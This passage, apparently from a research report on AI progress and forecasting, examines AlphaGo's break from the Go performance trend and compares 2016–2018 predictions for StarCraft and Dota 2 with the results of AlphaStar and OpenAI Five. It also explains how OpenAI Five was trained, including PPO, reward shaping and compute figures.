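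The choice of measure also matters for the match with Lee. A rough estimate from AlphaGo's games with Fan puts Lee at about 3,440 on DeepMind's scale, some 1,500 points above Crazy Stone. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, public programs would have caught up in about 2023, which makes AlphaGo seven years early. Measured in ranks, however, Crazy Stone was only about three below the best professionals. At 230 points per rank, that is a gap of 690 points, which public programs would have closed in about three and a half years at the same rate.

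DeepMind's scale may exaggerate the gap between programs and people, because it connects them through only ten games between Fan and AlphaGo. It puts Fan 979 points above Crazy Stone, or more than four ranks. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur rated about two ranks below Fan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1, which implies a gap of about three ranks between Fan and Crazy Stone. Those four games are also weak evidence, but they suggest that the answer lies between the two measures, and that AlphaGo was several years ahead of the public programs rather than a decade.

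### The thirty-year climb

The research group AI Impacts measured how long Go programs took to cross the whole range of human ability. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. The early data are poor, but programs seem to have passed human beginners by 1987. The group dated superhuman play to 2017, so going from beginner to superhuman took more than 30 years.

AI Impacts chose 2017 over 2016 because winning a match doesn't prove that a program is stronger than its opponent. The version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May won 11 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero that October. If the May version would win more than 11% of its games against Ke, as its 3–0 result suggests, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half of its own games against him.

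The blogger Scott Alexander made the same history sound much faster. In his account, the best program in 1997 needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old, and a program beat Lee less than two decades later. In six months, programs went from never having won an even game against a professional to beating a world champion. But the trainees in such handicap matches were about amateur 6 dan, stronger than nearly all adult players. Beating one of them with 11 stones suggests a strength of 5 or 6 kyu, well above a beginner.

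People continued to argue about this in later online discussions. One participant suggested that Go programs had instantly gone from too weak to train against to far stronger than any human. Another replied that Zen was already better than the vast majority of hobbyists in 2011, and that by 2014 it was probably useful even to people preparing to become professionals. This person also thought Lee was right that he could have beaten the AlphaGo of October 2015. When asked about Alexander's account, they called it accurate but said that leaving out 2011 to 2015 made progress look more sudden than it was.

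The 30-year figure doesn't show whether AlphaGo broke the trend, because a long period of progress can still end in a jump. After public programs stalled, AlphaGo raised the record from 6 dan to roughly 9 dan in about a year, three times the long-run rate.

### Few resources or a small missing piece

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that AlphaGo was a large improvement on earlier programs. They disagree about why it happened and whether to expect similar jumps in more important technologies.

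Christiano's explanation is that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. A few programmers with small budgets leave many improvements untried, so a well-funded team can make several at once. He expects this to happen less often as a technology becomes valuable, because many companies will already be competing to improve it. Most progress will then come from many small improvements and steadily rising spending.

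Yudkowsky answers that technique can improve gradually even when performance jumps. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that an earlier program with 19 of the 20 critical insights won't necessarily have 95% of the later program's ability. Nearly everything in AlphaGo already existed, including tree search, neural networks and the chips that ran them. He wrote that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation", "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

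DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed support him on this point, since it lost more than three ranks without its policy network. But a similar network had been public since December 2014, and other programmers were already combining such networks with MCTS. This favours Christiano, because it suggests that the same improvement would have come anyway and that DeepMind's resources made it come sooner.

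Both explanations could be true of Go. A few additions can greatly improve a program, and perhaps nobody made them earlier because so few people were trying. The disagreement is about whether more competition would have spread the improvement over several years.

Someone in an earlier online discussion thought DeepMind's money probably explained the jump, and expected smaller funding gaps for economically useful systems. Another participant replied that very few groups were then trying to build general AI and DeepMind was by far the best funded, so a similar gap could appear there too, though they found this fairly implausible. According to Issawiki, the economist Robin Hanson concludes little from AlphaGo for a different reason. Go is a single narrow skill, and he doubts that a jump in one skill is much evidence about technologies that must do many things well.

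### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo as a success for his view without having made a clear prediction that conflicted with Christiano's. He asked Yudkowsky to bet on similar future events. Such bets would test both views better than AlphaGo can, because both men interpreted AlphaGo after seeing the result.

For Go, the most useful evidence would be DeepMind's own record of the program's strength. The questions on Issawiki include whether the program improved suddenly inside the company, how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best one was. Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if one small change had suddenly added several ranks when a large team was already working with plenty of hardware. Steady improvement as DeepMind added people, training and computers would strengthen Christiano's case instead.

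The limited public evidence suggests that AlphaGo improved steadily within DeepMind, by almost half a rank a month from February 2015 until the match with Lee. But that rate is based on only three data points, and a jump could have occurred between any two of them.

Christiano would also have to show that fields with more investment see smaller jumps. Chess is a useful comparison because he says Go received much less development effort. Grace found that chess programs improved fairly smoothly for decades, by about 50 Elo points a year, but that most of the progress after 2006 came with one new version of a program called Rybka. On equal hardware, a later version of Rybka was a little over 200 points stronger than the best program of 2006. The single-machine version of AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by nearly five times that margin. The smaller jump in chess fits Christiano's explanation, but Rybka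 also shows that a single program could still produce a jump in a game people had worked on for half a century.

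## Forecasts for StarCraft and Dota 2 from 2016 to early 2018

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, many AI researchers picked StarCraft as the next contest between people and machines. StarCraft is a war game that Blizzard released in 1998. Each player mines resources, puts up buildings that produce an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. The sequel, StarCraft II, works similarly. In 2011, Hassabis had called StarCraft "the next step up" from games like Go, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Computers That Crush Humans at Games Might Have Met Their Match* (Cheng, 2016).

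Forecasts about Dota 2 from these years are much rarer, probably because OpenAI didn't reveal its work on the game until August 2017. But the two games are hard for programs mostly for the same reasons, so the StarCraft forecasts are the best evidence of how people judged this kind of game before OpenAI Five.

### Why AlphaGo's search wouldn't work

AlphaGo could look ahead because a Go program sees the whole board and can work out the result of a move almost instantly. In StarCraft and Dota 2, a program can't see most of what its opponent is doing, so it doesn't know the position it would have to search from. Looking ahead is also slow. OpenAI reported that Dota 2's code takes milliseconds to compute each frame, while chess and Go programs need only nanoseconds to update the board. A 45-minute game has about 80,000 frames, so simulating one to the end would take 80 seconds at one millisecond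 per frame, and Go programs simulate thousands of games for a single move.

There are also far more moves to consider. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) counted about 10<sup>8</sup> possible actions at each step in *StarCraft II*, a number that depends partly on how finely one divides the clickable screen. Each player may command hundreds of units, and both players act at the same time.

| | Go | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
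|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per game | About 150 | Up to about 10,800 | About 20,000 |
| Options per decision | About 250 | About 10<sup>8</sup> | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| What a player sees of the opponent | Everything | Only what is near their own units | Only what is near their own units and buildings |

The StarCraft II figure assumes an hour-long game and DeepMind's rate of about 180 actions a minute. Many games last only a few minutes.

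The video games are harder than Go, but by less than the difference in the number of decisions implies. OpenAI noted that most actions in Dota 2, such as telling a hero to walk somewhere, matter little individually, while almost every move in Go has strategic importance. But some of the 20,000 actions do affect the whole game, and the program has to find out which.

### The case for hierarchical reinforcement learning

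Suppose a program wins a 45-minute game because of something it built in the third minute. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm then makes every action in that game slightly more likely, including the mistakes. Mistakes are more common in losses, so over many games the program learns to avoid them. But each game gives only one result, and the more actions share that result, the more games it takes to tell good actions from bad ones. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

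Programmers usually limit the problem by discounting later rewards. A reward that arrives *n* steps after an action counts for γ<sup>n</sup> of its full value, where γ is slightly less than 1. The reward loses half its weight after

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma}$$

steps. In Dota 2, where OpenAI's program acted 7.5 times a second, a γ of 0.998 gives 346 steps, or 46 seconds. A short half-life makes learning easier because the program connects an action only with what happens soon afterwards. The cost is that it learns almost nothing about slow consequences.

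OpenAI Five used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that limits how far each update changes the program's behaviour. By OpenAI's count, the longest half-life (the delay that halves a reward's value) was half a second in the paper that introduced PPO and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, a program for Atari games. With a half-life of 4.4 seconds, a reward one minute away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. Researchers had good reason to doubt that such algorithms could learn a strategy whose rewards come 20 minutes later.

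In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one network picks a sub-task, such as capturing a tower, and another carries it out through individual actions. If each sub-task lasts a minute, the first network makes only 45 choices in a 45-minute game, fewer than a player makes in a game of Go. The second network takes about 450 actions per sub-task and can get a reward as soon as it finishes one. Good strategies also become easier to discover, because a program might build a new base by trying random sub-tasks, which it would almost never do by clicking at random. The difficulty is that either programmers must choose useful sub-tasks or the program must find them.

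DeepMind made part of this argument when it announced its StarCraft II project in November 2016. A player who wants to build a new base has to coordinate mouse clicks, the camera and the available resources. DeepMind (2016) wrote that this "makes actions and planning hierarchical", which is a challenge for reinforcement learning. It also said it was "still a long way" from being able to challenge a professional.

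The following August, DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals, who led the work, and his co-authors tested standard reinforcement learning programs on StarCraft II. The programs reached about the level of a novice in small exercises, such as moving a soldier to a marker, but made no significant progress in the full game. Vinyals said in WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017) that the game would "require us to innovate in planning, memory, and how we deal with uncertainty".

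These statements show that leading researchers expected to need new ideas. They are weaker evidence that researchers generally believed long games needed hierarchical methods in particular. OpenAI stated that belief most clearly in June 2018, alongside a result that contradicted it.

In November 2017 Szymon Sidor, who worked on OpenAI's Dota 2 project, said on the Y Combinator podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that people invent additions to their models to deal with hard problems, but that there was "very little research happening on actually understanding the existing methods and their limits". The same objection applies to DeepMind's test on the full StarCraft game. Standard programs failed with the training they got, but the test didn't show whether they would have failed with much more.

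The question was still open among StarCraft researchers in September 2018. *TStarBots* (2018) describes two programs from the Chinese company Tencent. One chose from a flat list of actions, and the other used a hierarchy that its programmers had specified by hand. The researchers thought a hierarchy would better capture how actions depend on each other, and wrote that programs were still far from professional level in the full game.

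### What machine learning researchers expected in 2016

The best evidence of what experts expected is a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran from May 3 to June 28, 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found only small differences, though respondents averaged fewer citations and about two and a half years' less experience.

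The survey covered 32 specific tasks, and each researcher got a random four. Two of the tasks bear on games like these:

- **StarCraft:** "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", using only a video of the screen.
- **Go with human-level practice:** Defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. The survey estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and Lee 50,000 in his life, so a program would have to learn from about 2,000 times fewer games.

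The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a task being feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others estimated that chance at 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers below come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and the sample sizes and combined estimates come from Grace and colleagues.

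| | StarCraft | Go with human-level practice |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers asked | 24 | 42 |
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 3.5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 5 | 8.5 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 10 | 19.5 |
| Chance within 10 years | 70% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 90% | 25% |
| Chance within 50 years | 99% | 60% |
| Combined estimate, years until a 50% chance | 6 | 17.6 |

Grace and her colleagues combined the two kinds of answer by fitting a probability curve to each person's three numbers and averaging the curves. The average for Go hides a large disagreement. Researchers who gave years put the chance at 50% within 8.5 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at only 10% within 10 years. The StarCraft answers are more consistent, but they come from just 24 people.

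The combined StarCraft estimate was mid-2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, five games to none in December 2018, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. By October 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of players, according to Smithsonian Magazine. If beating a professional counts, the estimate was about three and a half years too late.

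The milestone as worded, though, was harder than ranking above 99.8% of players. It required a program to play from video and win half its games against the best players. Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that neither the StarCraft nor the Go milestone had been met. By that standard, the researchers who gave StarCraft a 50% chance within five years were slightly too optimistic.

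Levermore also scored the forecasts as a whole, using the median answers from the researchers who gave years. By his count, laboratories had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and the forecasts implied about 9. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times later would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and making them 1.5 times sooner would have worsened it to 0.29.

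That is a modest success, since someone who knew that 10 of the 32 tasks would succeed, but not which ones, could have answered 31% every time and scored about 0.215. Levermore's method also put the researchers at a disadvantage by rounding their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given. But the score is no evidence that they were generally too pessimistic, and Levermore thought progress in playing games had been slower than they expected.

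These researchers did not treat StarCraft as a distant goal either, even though it combined all the difficulties of real-time games. They were asked when AI would succeed at it, not how, so some may have expected the necessary new methods to arrive within six years.

### StarCraft players and programmers

Professional players were far more dismissive. During AlphaGo's match against Lee in Seoul, Lim Yo-hwan, a retired StarCraft champion known as BoxeR, said StarCraft was "an area where AI cannot catch up" because it depends so much on adapting strategy to the situation. Kotaku Australia reported his remarks and noted that promoting the game was part of a former champion's job.

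Others thought computers would struggle with deception. Eugene Kim, whom many considered the best player in the world, told Cheng in April 2016 that a computer would have to "learn how to lie" before it could win. David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran an annual contest for StarCraft programs, answered that a program doesn't need to understand lying, because it would treat a bluff as one more strategy and use it if it led to wins. Churchill was right about that. Sixteen months later, according to The Verge, OpenAI's first Dota 2 program had taught itself to start an attack and cancel it at the last second, which made the opponent dodge for no reason.

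In 2017 MIT Technology Review asked two leading StarCraft players about their chances against AI. Byun Hyun Woo, the 24-year-old winner of the 2016 StarCraft II world championship, didn't think AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He had noticed AlphaGo reacting badly to unexpected situations, and thought it was still hard to build a program good at both short-term and long-term decisions. Lee Jaedong, who had recently retired, was less confident because programs never tire and can give tens of thousands of commands a minute, compared with several hundred for a top player.

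The people who built StarCraft programs mostly expected to need several more years to beat the best humans. Their programs could control units extremely fast but were poor at strategy. Kim Kyung-joong of Sejong University in Seoul said in March 2016 that people could always beat the programs with a better mix of units or a surprise attack on the main base (Tyson, 2016, *Starcraft AI needs several more years work to beat best humans*).

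On October 31, 2017, Song Byung-gu, a former world champion, beat four of these programs, including one from Facebook and one from Kim's group, in a total of 27 minutes, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. Song said that only a few companies and laboratories were working on StarCraft, and that programs might start winning in less than three to four years if Google, Facebook and others put in more people, as Lee Min-hyung reported in *'AI still has long way to go'*.

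Churchill guessed five to ten years in the MIT Technology Review article and five years in WIRED that August. Both times, he warned that Go experts had given similar answers just before AlphaGo.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Compared with AlphaStar's win over TLO, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | BoxeR | AI cannot catch up | Wrong within three years |
| March 2016 | Kim Kyung-joong | Several years | About right, at 2¾ years |
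| 2017 | Byun | Not in his lifetime | Wrong within two years |
| 2017 | Churchill | 5 to 10 years | About 3½ to 8½ years too late |
| August 2017 | Churchill | 5 years | More than 3½ years too late |
| October 2017 | Song | Under 3 to 4 years, with enough investment | Within the limit |

The comparison favors AlphaStar. Byun was a world champion, and beating TLO doesn't show that AlphaStar could have beaten Byun. Also, some of these forecasts were about the original StarCraft, which AlphaStar didn't play.

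As with Go, forecasters went wrong by judging from the programs they could see. Churchill knew the contest programs better than almost anyone. When MIT Technology Review asked him after the 2018 contest how they compared with professionals, he said, "We aren't even close." He was right about those programs, but AlphaStar beat TLO soon afterwards. Song, who had just won easily, did better by asking what would happen if large companies joined in.

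DeepMind's own researchers were cautious too, at least in public. In March 2018, Vinyals didn't know whether their program would be able to beat the best players. When someone asked on November 3 whether people could play against it that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research". The program beat TLO less than six weeks later.

Forecasters on Metaculus came closer. On the question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, the final median of 258 people's forecasts was August 2019. DeepMind announced AlphaStar's victories on January 24, 2019, about six and a half months before that median and just before the middle half of the forecasts, which began on January 29. But users could update their forecasts until the end, so the final median is weak evidence of what they expected in 2016 or 2017.

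### The one-against-one Dota 2 bot

On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's first Dota 2 program beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, in a one-on-one match on the main stage of The International, the game's largest tournament. Both played the same hero, Shadow Fiend. One-on-one games are much shorter than team games because a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower.

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had learned "from scratch by self-play", without imitating people or searching ahead. Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a more complicated account. The bot was rewarded for winning, but also for things like staying healthy and landing the killing blow on enemy soldiers, which earns gold. Programmers gave it a few dozen combinations of items to choose from and separately trained it in a standard trick, blocking its own soldiers' path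 at the start of the game.

The additional rewards made the credit assignment problem easier because they gave the bot feedback on its play before the game ended. OpenAI later trained a version that got a reward only for winning. It learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off at the strength of a semi-professional. Existing methods could therefore learn the short game without the additional rewards, though not nearly as well.

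Self-play alone had also left the bot with a narrow range of experience. In March 2017 an early version could beat scripted programs, but human opponents confused it. OpenAI began randomly varying the units' health, speed and other properties during training, and the bot started to beat people.

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot then improved very quickly. OpenAI tracked its progress against players with known matchmaking ratings, which measure strength in the game. About 15% of players have ratings below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

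| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Amateur tester | 1,500 | Bot wins |
| June 30 | Amateur tester | 3,000 | Bot wins most games |
| July 8 | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | Bot barely gets its first win |
| August 7 | Blitz, former professional | 6,200 | Bot wins 3–0 |
| August 7 | Pajkatt, professional | 8,500 | Bot wins 2–1 |
| August 7 | CC&C, professional | 8,900 | Bot wins 3–0 |
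| August 9 | Arteezy, top professional | 10,000 | Bot wins 10–0 |
| August 10 | SumaiL, top one-against-one player | 8,300 | Bot wins 6–0 |
| August 11 | Dendi, former world champion | 7,300 | Bot wins 2–0 |

The amateur rated 1,500 said on May 8 that he was improving faster than the bot, but three months later the bot was beating professionals.

The three professionals who played the bot on August 7 also made a forecast, agreeing that SumaiL would figure out how to beat it. Arteezy said that SumaiL could figure out the August 9 version. SumaiL lost all six games to the August 10 version and called it unbeatable, but he then beat the August 9 version two games to one, so Arteezy had judged that version correctly. Like the Go professionals who studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, the players were assessing a version of the program that its developers were about to replace.

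SumaiL's "unbeatable" didn't last either. OpenAI let people at the tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try anything they liked, and they found three ways to win:

- They repeatedly lured the bot's soldiers into chasing them around the map, so that nothing protected its tower and it eventually fell.
- They bought two items that made them faster than the bot, killed it early and used that advantage to kill it again.
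- Several strong players killed it at the very start by landing three to five attacks in quick succession.

OpenAI thought it could fix these weaknesses in the one-on-one game by training the bot against them. It had already done so after Pajkatt won a game by buying an unusual item early. But it expected such surprises to be a normal part of the five-player game.

### Few forecasts for the five-player game

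After Dendi's defeat, OpenAI wrote that "1v1 is complicated, but 5v5 is an ocean of complexity", and that solving it would mean pushing the limits of AI further. Its plans suggest that it believed this. OpenAI named behavioural cloning, which trains a program to copy people's actions, as one well-established place to start. It had collected 5.8 million games between expert players for this, but OpenAI Five ended up using no human games.

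OpenAI still suggested an early date. Inverse reported that Greg Brockman, one of its founders, raised the possibility of a full team of bots by saying "Just wait for next year's International". He was forecasting when a team might be ready to compete in public, and he didn't say it would beat the champions.

Outsiders mostly explained why the one-against-one result was less impressive than it looked. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* argued that the conditions had favoured the bot and that people didn't have to worry about machines taking over professional gaming "just yet". Alex Irpan, a reinforcement learning researcher, compared the bot in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) to a program that could beat professionals at the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, but only with one character on one stage. He suspected that OpenAI had made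 few breakthroughs and had mainly done the hard work of getting an off-the-shelf algorithm to train.

Irpan's guess about the method was good, since OpenAI Five used a larger version of the same system. In 2017 the lack of a new algorithm was a reason to be less impressed by the result, but it could also have been a reason to expect more progress, because OpenAI hadn't yet found out how far the existing algorithm would go.

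None of these people gave a date by which a program would or would not beat a professional team, and almost none of the public statements by Dota 2 players and commentators before June 2018 did either. Most were reactions to games the bot had already won. The professionals' expectation that SumaiL would beat the bot is one of the few real predictions, and it covered only the next few days of the one-against-one game. So there is little evidence that the Dota 2 community confidently predicted that five bots could never beat a top team. Some players may well have thought so, but the easiest statements to find are about StarCraft.

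The clearest attempt to draw a general lesson from the bot's victory also concerned StarCraft. On December 13, 2017, members of the StarCraft forum TeamLiquid discussed whether a program would need five to ten years or more to beat professionals. One member, Excludos, replied that an AI had just beaten some of the world's best Dota players after two weeks of training, and asked how StarCraft could take that long. Excludos had the training time wrong and ignored the difference between controlling one hero and controlling an army, but AlphaStar beat TLO 364 days later.

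## OpenAI Five's results against the predictions, June 2018 to April 2019

On June 25, 2018, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five had started beating amateur teams at a restricted version of Dota 2. OpenAI aimed to beat top professionals that August at The International, the game's annual championship, but warned, "We may not succeed." OpenAI Five lost both its games there. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, using an algorithm that OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected to be enough.

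### How OpenAI Five learned

Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. At every decision, each copy received about 16,000 values describing what its team could see, such as the position and health of every visible unit, and gave each possible action a probability. The core of the network was an LSTM, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, so each copy could take account of things that were no longer visible, such as an enemy who had just walked out of view. The final version had about 159 million trainable parameters.

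Berner and colleagues describe the training as a loop:

1. Thousands of copies of Dota 2 ran at once, with the program playing both sides. The newest version played itself in 80% of games and, as in AlphaGo's training, an older version in the rest.
2. After every 34 seconds of play, each game sent its observations, actions and rewards to a pool of GPUs.
3. The GPUs calculated how to adjust the network so that it would take successful actions more often, and averaged their results.
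4. After 32 such adjustments, OpenAI's system sent the new version to the games, which continued with it from where they were.

During training, OpenAI Five earned 5 points for winning a game. Because that reward came so late, OpenAI added earlier ones for things that experienced players consider useful. A hero gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collected and lost 1 point for dying, and destroying an enemy barracks earned 6 points. OpenAI then subtracted the other team's average score from each hero's, so a hero gained only by doing better than its opponents.

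Heroes collect far more rewards late in a game, which could have taught the program to neglect the early stages. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 30 minutes, the 6-point reward for destroying a barracks had fallen to 6 × 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.3 points.

OpenAI also had to decide how much a hero should benefit from its teammates' success. If a hero earned ρ points and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

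$$(1-\tau)\rho + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

During training, OpenAI raised a parameter, τ, that it called "team spirit" from 0.3 to 1. If one hero earns a point and its four teammates earn nothing, that hero gets 0.76 points and each teammate gets 0.06 at a team spirit of 0.3, while all five get 0.2 at a team spirit of 1. The heroes could therefore learn to fight individually before they learned to make sacrifices for the team.

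### Proximal Policy Optimization

The third step of the loop used PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simple and reliable way to train many kinds of program. The algorithm starts from each action's "advantage". The network that chooses actions also estimates how much reward it will collect from the current situation. If a hero attacks and then collects more reward than estimated, the attack has a positive advantage, and if it collects less, the advantage is negative.

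The obvious next step is to make actions with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. But the advantages come from games that a slightly older version played. If an adjustment changes the program's behaviour a lot, those games are no longer a good guide to how well its actions work, and its play can collapse. PPO guards against this by maximising the average, over all the recorded actions, of

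$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here *A* is the advantage and *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any *r* outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. OpenAI Five used an ε of 0.2.

Suppose the program took an action it had given a 10% probability, and the action worked well. Raising the probability to 12% increases the formula's value, but raising it further adds nothing. If the action worked badly, lowering its probability increases the value only until it reaches 8%. Taking the minimum matters when an adjustment moves a probability in the wrong direction. If a change that improves other actions also raises a bad action's probability to 15%, the full increase counts against the formula's value, so undoing that increase would raise the value.

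Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with an ε of 0.2, while the average without any limit on the changes was −0.39.

PPO has no separate level that plans in sub-tasks, as hierarchical methods do. OpenAI Five chose every action one at a time.

### What the computing power bought

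In June 2018, OpenAI ran the games on 128,000 CPU cores and trained the network on 256 GPUs. The program played about 180 years of Dota 2 a day. OpenAI later used as many as 1,536 GPUs for training alone, and the system learned from a new batch of about two million frames every two seconds. Training lasted ten months, with interruptions, and covered about 45,000 years of play. Berner and colleagues reported that the network was 20 times the size of AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long.

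OpenAI measured the total in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. The figures below include only the computation used to adjust the network, which made up about 30% of the cost of the final run.

| Version | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|
| One-against-one bot, 2017 | 8 |
| OpenAI Five, June 6, 2018 | 11 |
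| OpenAI Five, August 5, 2018 | 35 |
| OpenAI Five at The International, August 22–23, 2018 | About 100 |
| OpenAI Five against the world champions, April 13, 2019 | 770 |

The first three figures come from OpenAI (2018). The fourth follows from OpenAI's (2019) statement that the April version had used eight times as much compute as the version that lost in August.

Berner and colleagues compared training runs that differed in batch size. With batches eight times larger, the program reached a given skill level in 40% as many updates. Training was therefore faster, but it took about 3.2 times as much computation because each update used eight times as much data. The researchers estimated that larger batches shortened training from five months to two. They suspected that the benefit grows later in training, but they had tested only roughly the first week.

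More computers helped only if the data were fresh. Using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using data that were a few minutes old also slowed it markedly. Berner and colleagues concluded that data quality mattered even more than the amount of computation, at least early on.

### Learning from rewards minutes away

OpenAI discounted later rewards much less steeply than the paper that introduced PPO had. In the run it described in June 2018, it raised the discount factor γ from 0.998, which halves a reward's weight after 46 seconds, to 0.9997. At 0.9997, halving the weight takes

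$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln 0.9997} \approx 2{,}310$$

decisions. At 7.5 decisions a second, that is 308 seconds, or just over five minutes.

This small change in γ has a large effect over long periods. A reward that arrives 20 minutes after an action comes 9,000 decisions later. With a γ of 0.998, that reward counts for about one 67-millionth of its full value, so the program effectively ignores it. With a γ of 0.9997, it counts for about one fifteenth.

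A gentler discount helps only if the algorithm can still identify which actions led to the reward. Berner and colleagues tested this by continuing to train a skilled version of the program with different time horizons. They defined the horizon as the time per decision divided by 1 − γ, which is about 1.44 times the half-life. Versions with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes became stronger than one with a 3-minute horizon, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

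That is good evidence that PPO could learn plans lasting several minutes, but weaker evidence that it could connect an early decision with a win 40 minutes later, because the smaller rewards gave it feedback along the way. In a separate small-scale experiment, the researchers rewarded the program only for winning. It learned far more slowly but still consistently beat OpenAI's hand-scripted program, which could beat human beginners.

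### Forecasts for August 2018

Before announcing OpenAI Five, OpenAI arranged games against an amateur team and a semi-professional team, each of whose players trained together, "expecting to lose soundly". It won two of its first three games against each team. However, both sides had to use the same five heroes and could not use wards, which reveal part of the map, or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that gives valuable items to the team that kills it.

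Alex Irpan, the reinforcement learning researcher who had written about the 2017 bot, gave OpenAI about a 50% chance of beating a professional team at The International. He had expected such long games to need more than PPO. But the program was still improving with more training, so he thought the main question was whether OpenAI had enough time. He expected engineering to be the bottleneck, especially if the team had to train the program from scratch after adding wards and Roshan.

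OpenAI added both within a month and expanded the hero pool from 5 to 18. It reported that many commenters had thought this would take another year. OpenAI also avoided starting from scratch by using a technique it called surgery. When the team added an input or enlarged the network, it set the new parameters so that the program would initially play as before.

On August 5, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match in San Francisco against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that one of them, Fogged, joked before the match that the humans had a 20% chance. Filip Wolski of OpenAI said it "could go either way". Stephen Merity, an AI researcher and Dota 2 fan who blogs as Smerity, wrote in *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark* that OpenAI Five was unlikely to lose,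 and that he didn't expect it to lose at The International either.

OpenAI Five won the first two games in 21 and 24 minutes. It lost the third, for which the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes. Before that game started, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%.

This result made people more confident about The International. Fogged said, "The bots will win." His teammate MoonMeander thought professionals might lose a few games before bringing their chances closer to fifty-fifty. On Metaculus, 48 people answered the question *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*, and the final forecast was 89%. The community's score over the whole period was −142.5, the same as a constant forecast of 81% would have received.

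OpenAI Five lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming on August 22 and to a group of Chinese stars the next day. The 89% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.79, much worse than the 0.25 for Irpan's 50%. Irpan had also expected a one-sided result, whichever side won, but both games were close for a long time and lasted at least 45 minutes.

OpenAI's staff made a better forecast, but they knew about games that outsiders hadn't seen. Before the first game, Greg Brockman said the general consensus inside the company was "less than a 50 percent probability of winning", according to Brown's *OpenAI Bot Falls in First ‘Dota 2’ International Match*. On August 9, the program had won one game against the professional Team Secret and then lost two. It had also lost to several non-professional teams. Brockman disclosed these results the day before The International match, in a tweet quoted in The Register's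 *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros*, so anyone forecasting after that could have taken them into account.

The rules had also changed since August 5. In that match, each hero had its own indestructible courier, which brought healing items and let the program attack almost without pause. At The International, each team shared one courier that opponents could kill. OpenAI had begun training with this rule only six days before the second game. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) didn't attribute the losses to the change, and Team Secret's wins under the old rule support that view. But the change made the August 5 win less relevant to the next match than it seemed.

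### From two losses to the world champions

The losses left people divided about whether PPO was approaching its limit. In an online discussion after the second game, the pseudonymous writer gwern gave OpenAI Five "decent odds" of winning at the next International, in 2019, but noticed blind spots in its play and thought it might need a more systematic way to explore strategies. Another participant wrote, "I guess we are still waiting for the HRL moment," meaning hierarchical reinforcement learning. Brockman said after the losses that the program's learning curves hadn't levelled off. He added that it would be "quite a cool finding" if the approach didn't scale to the best human players.

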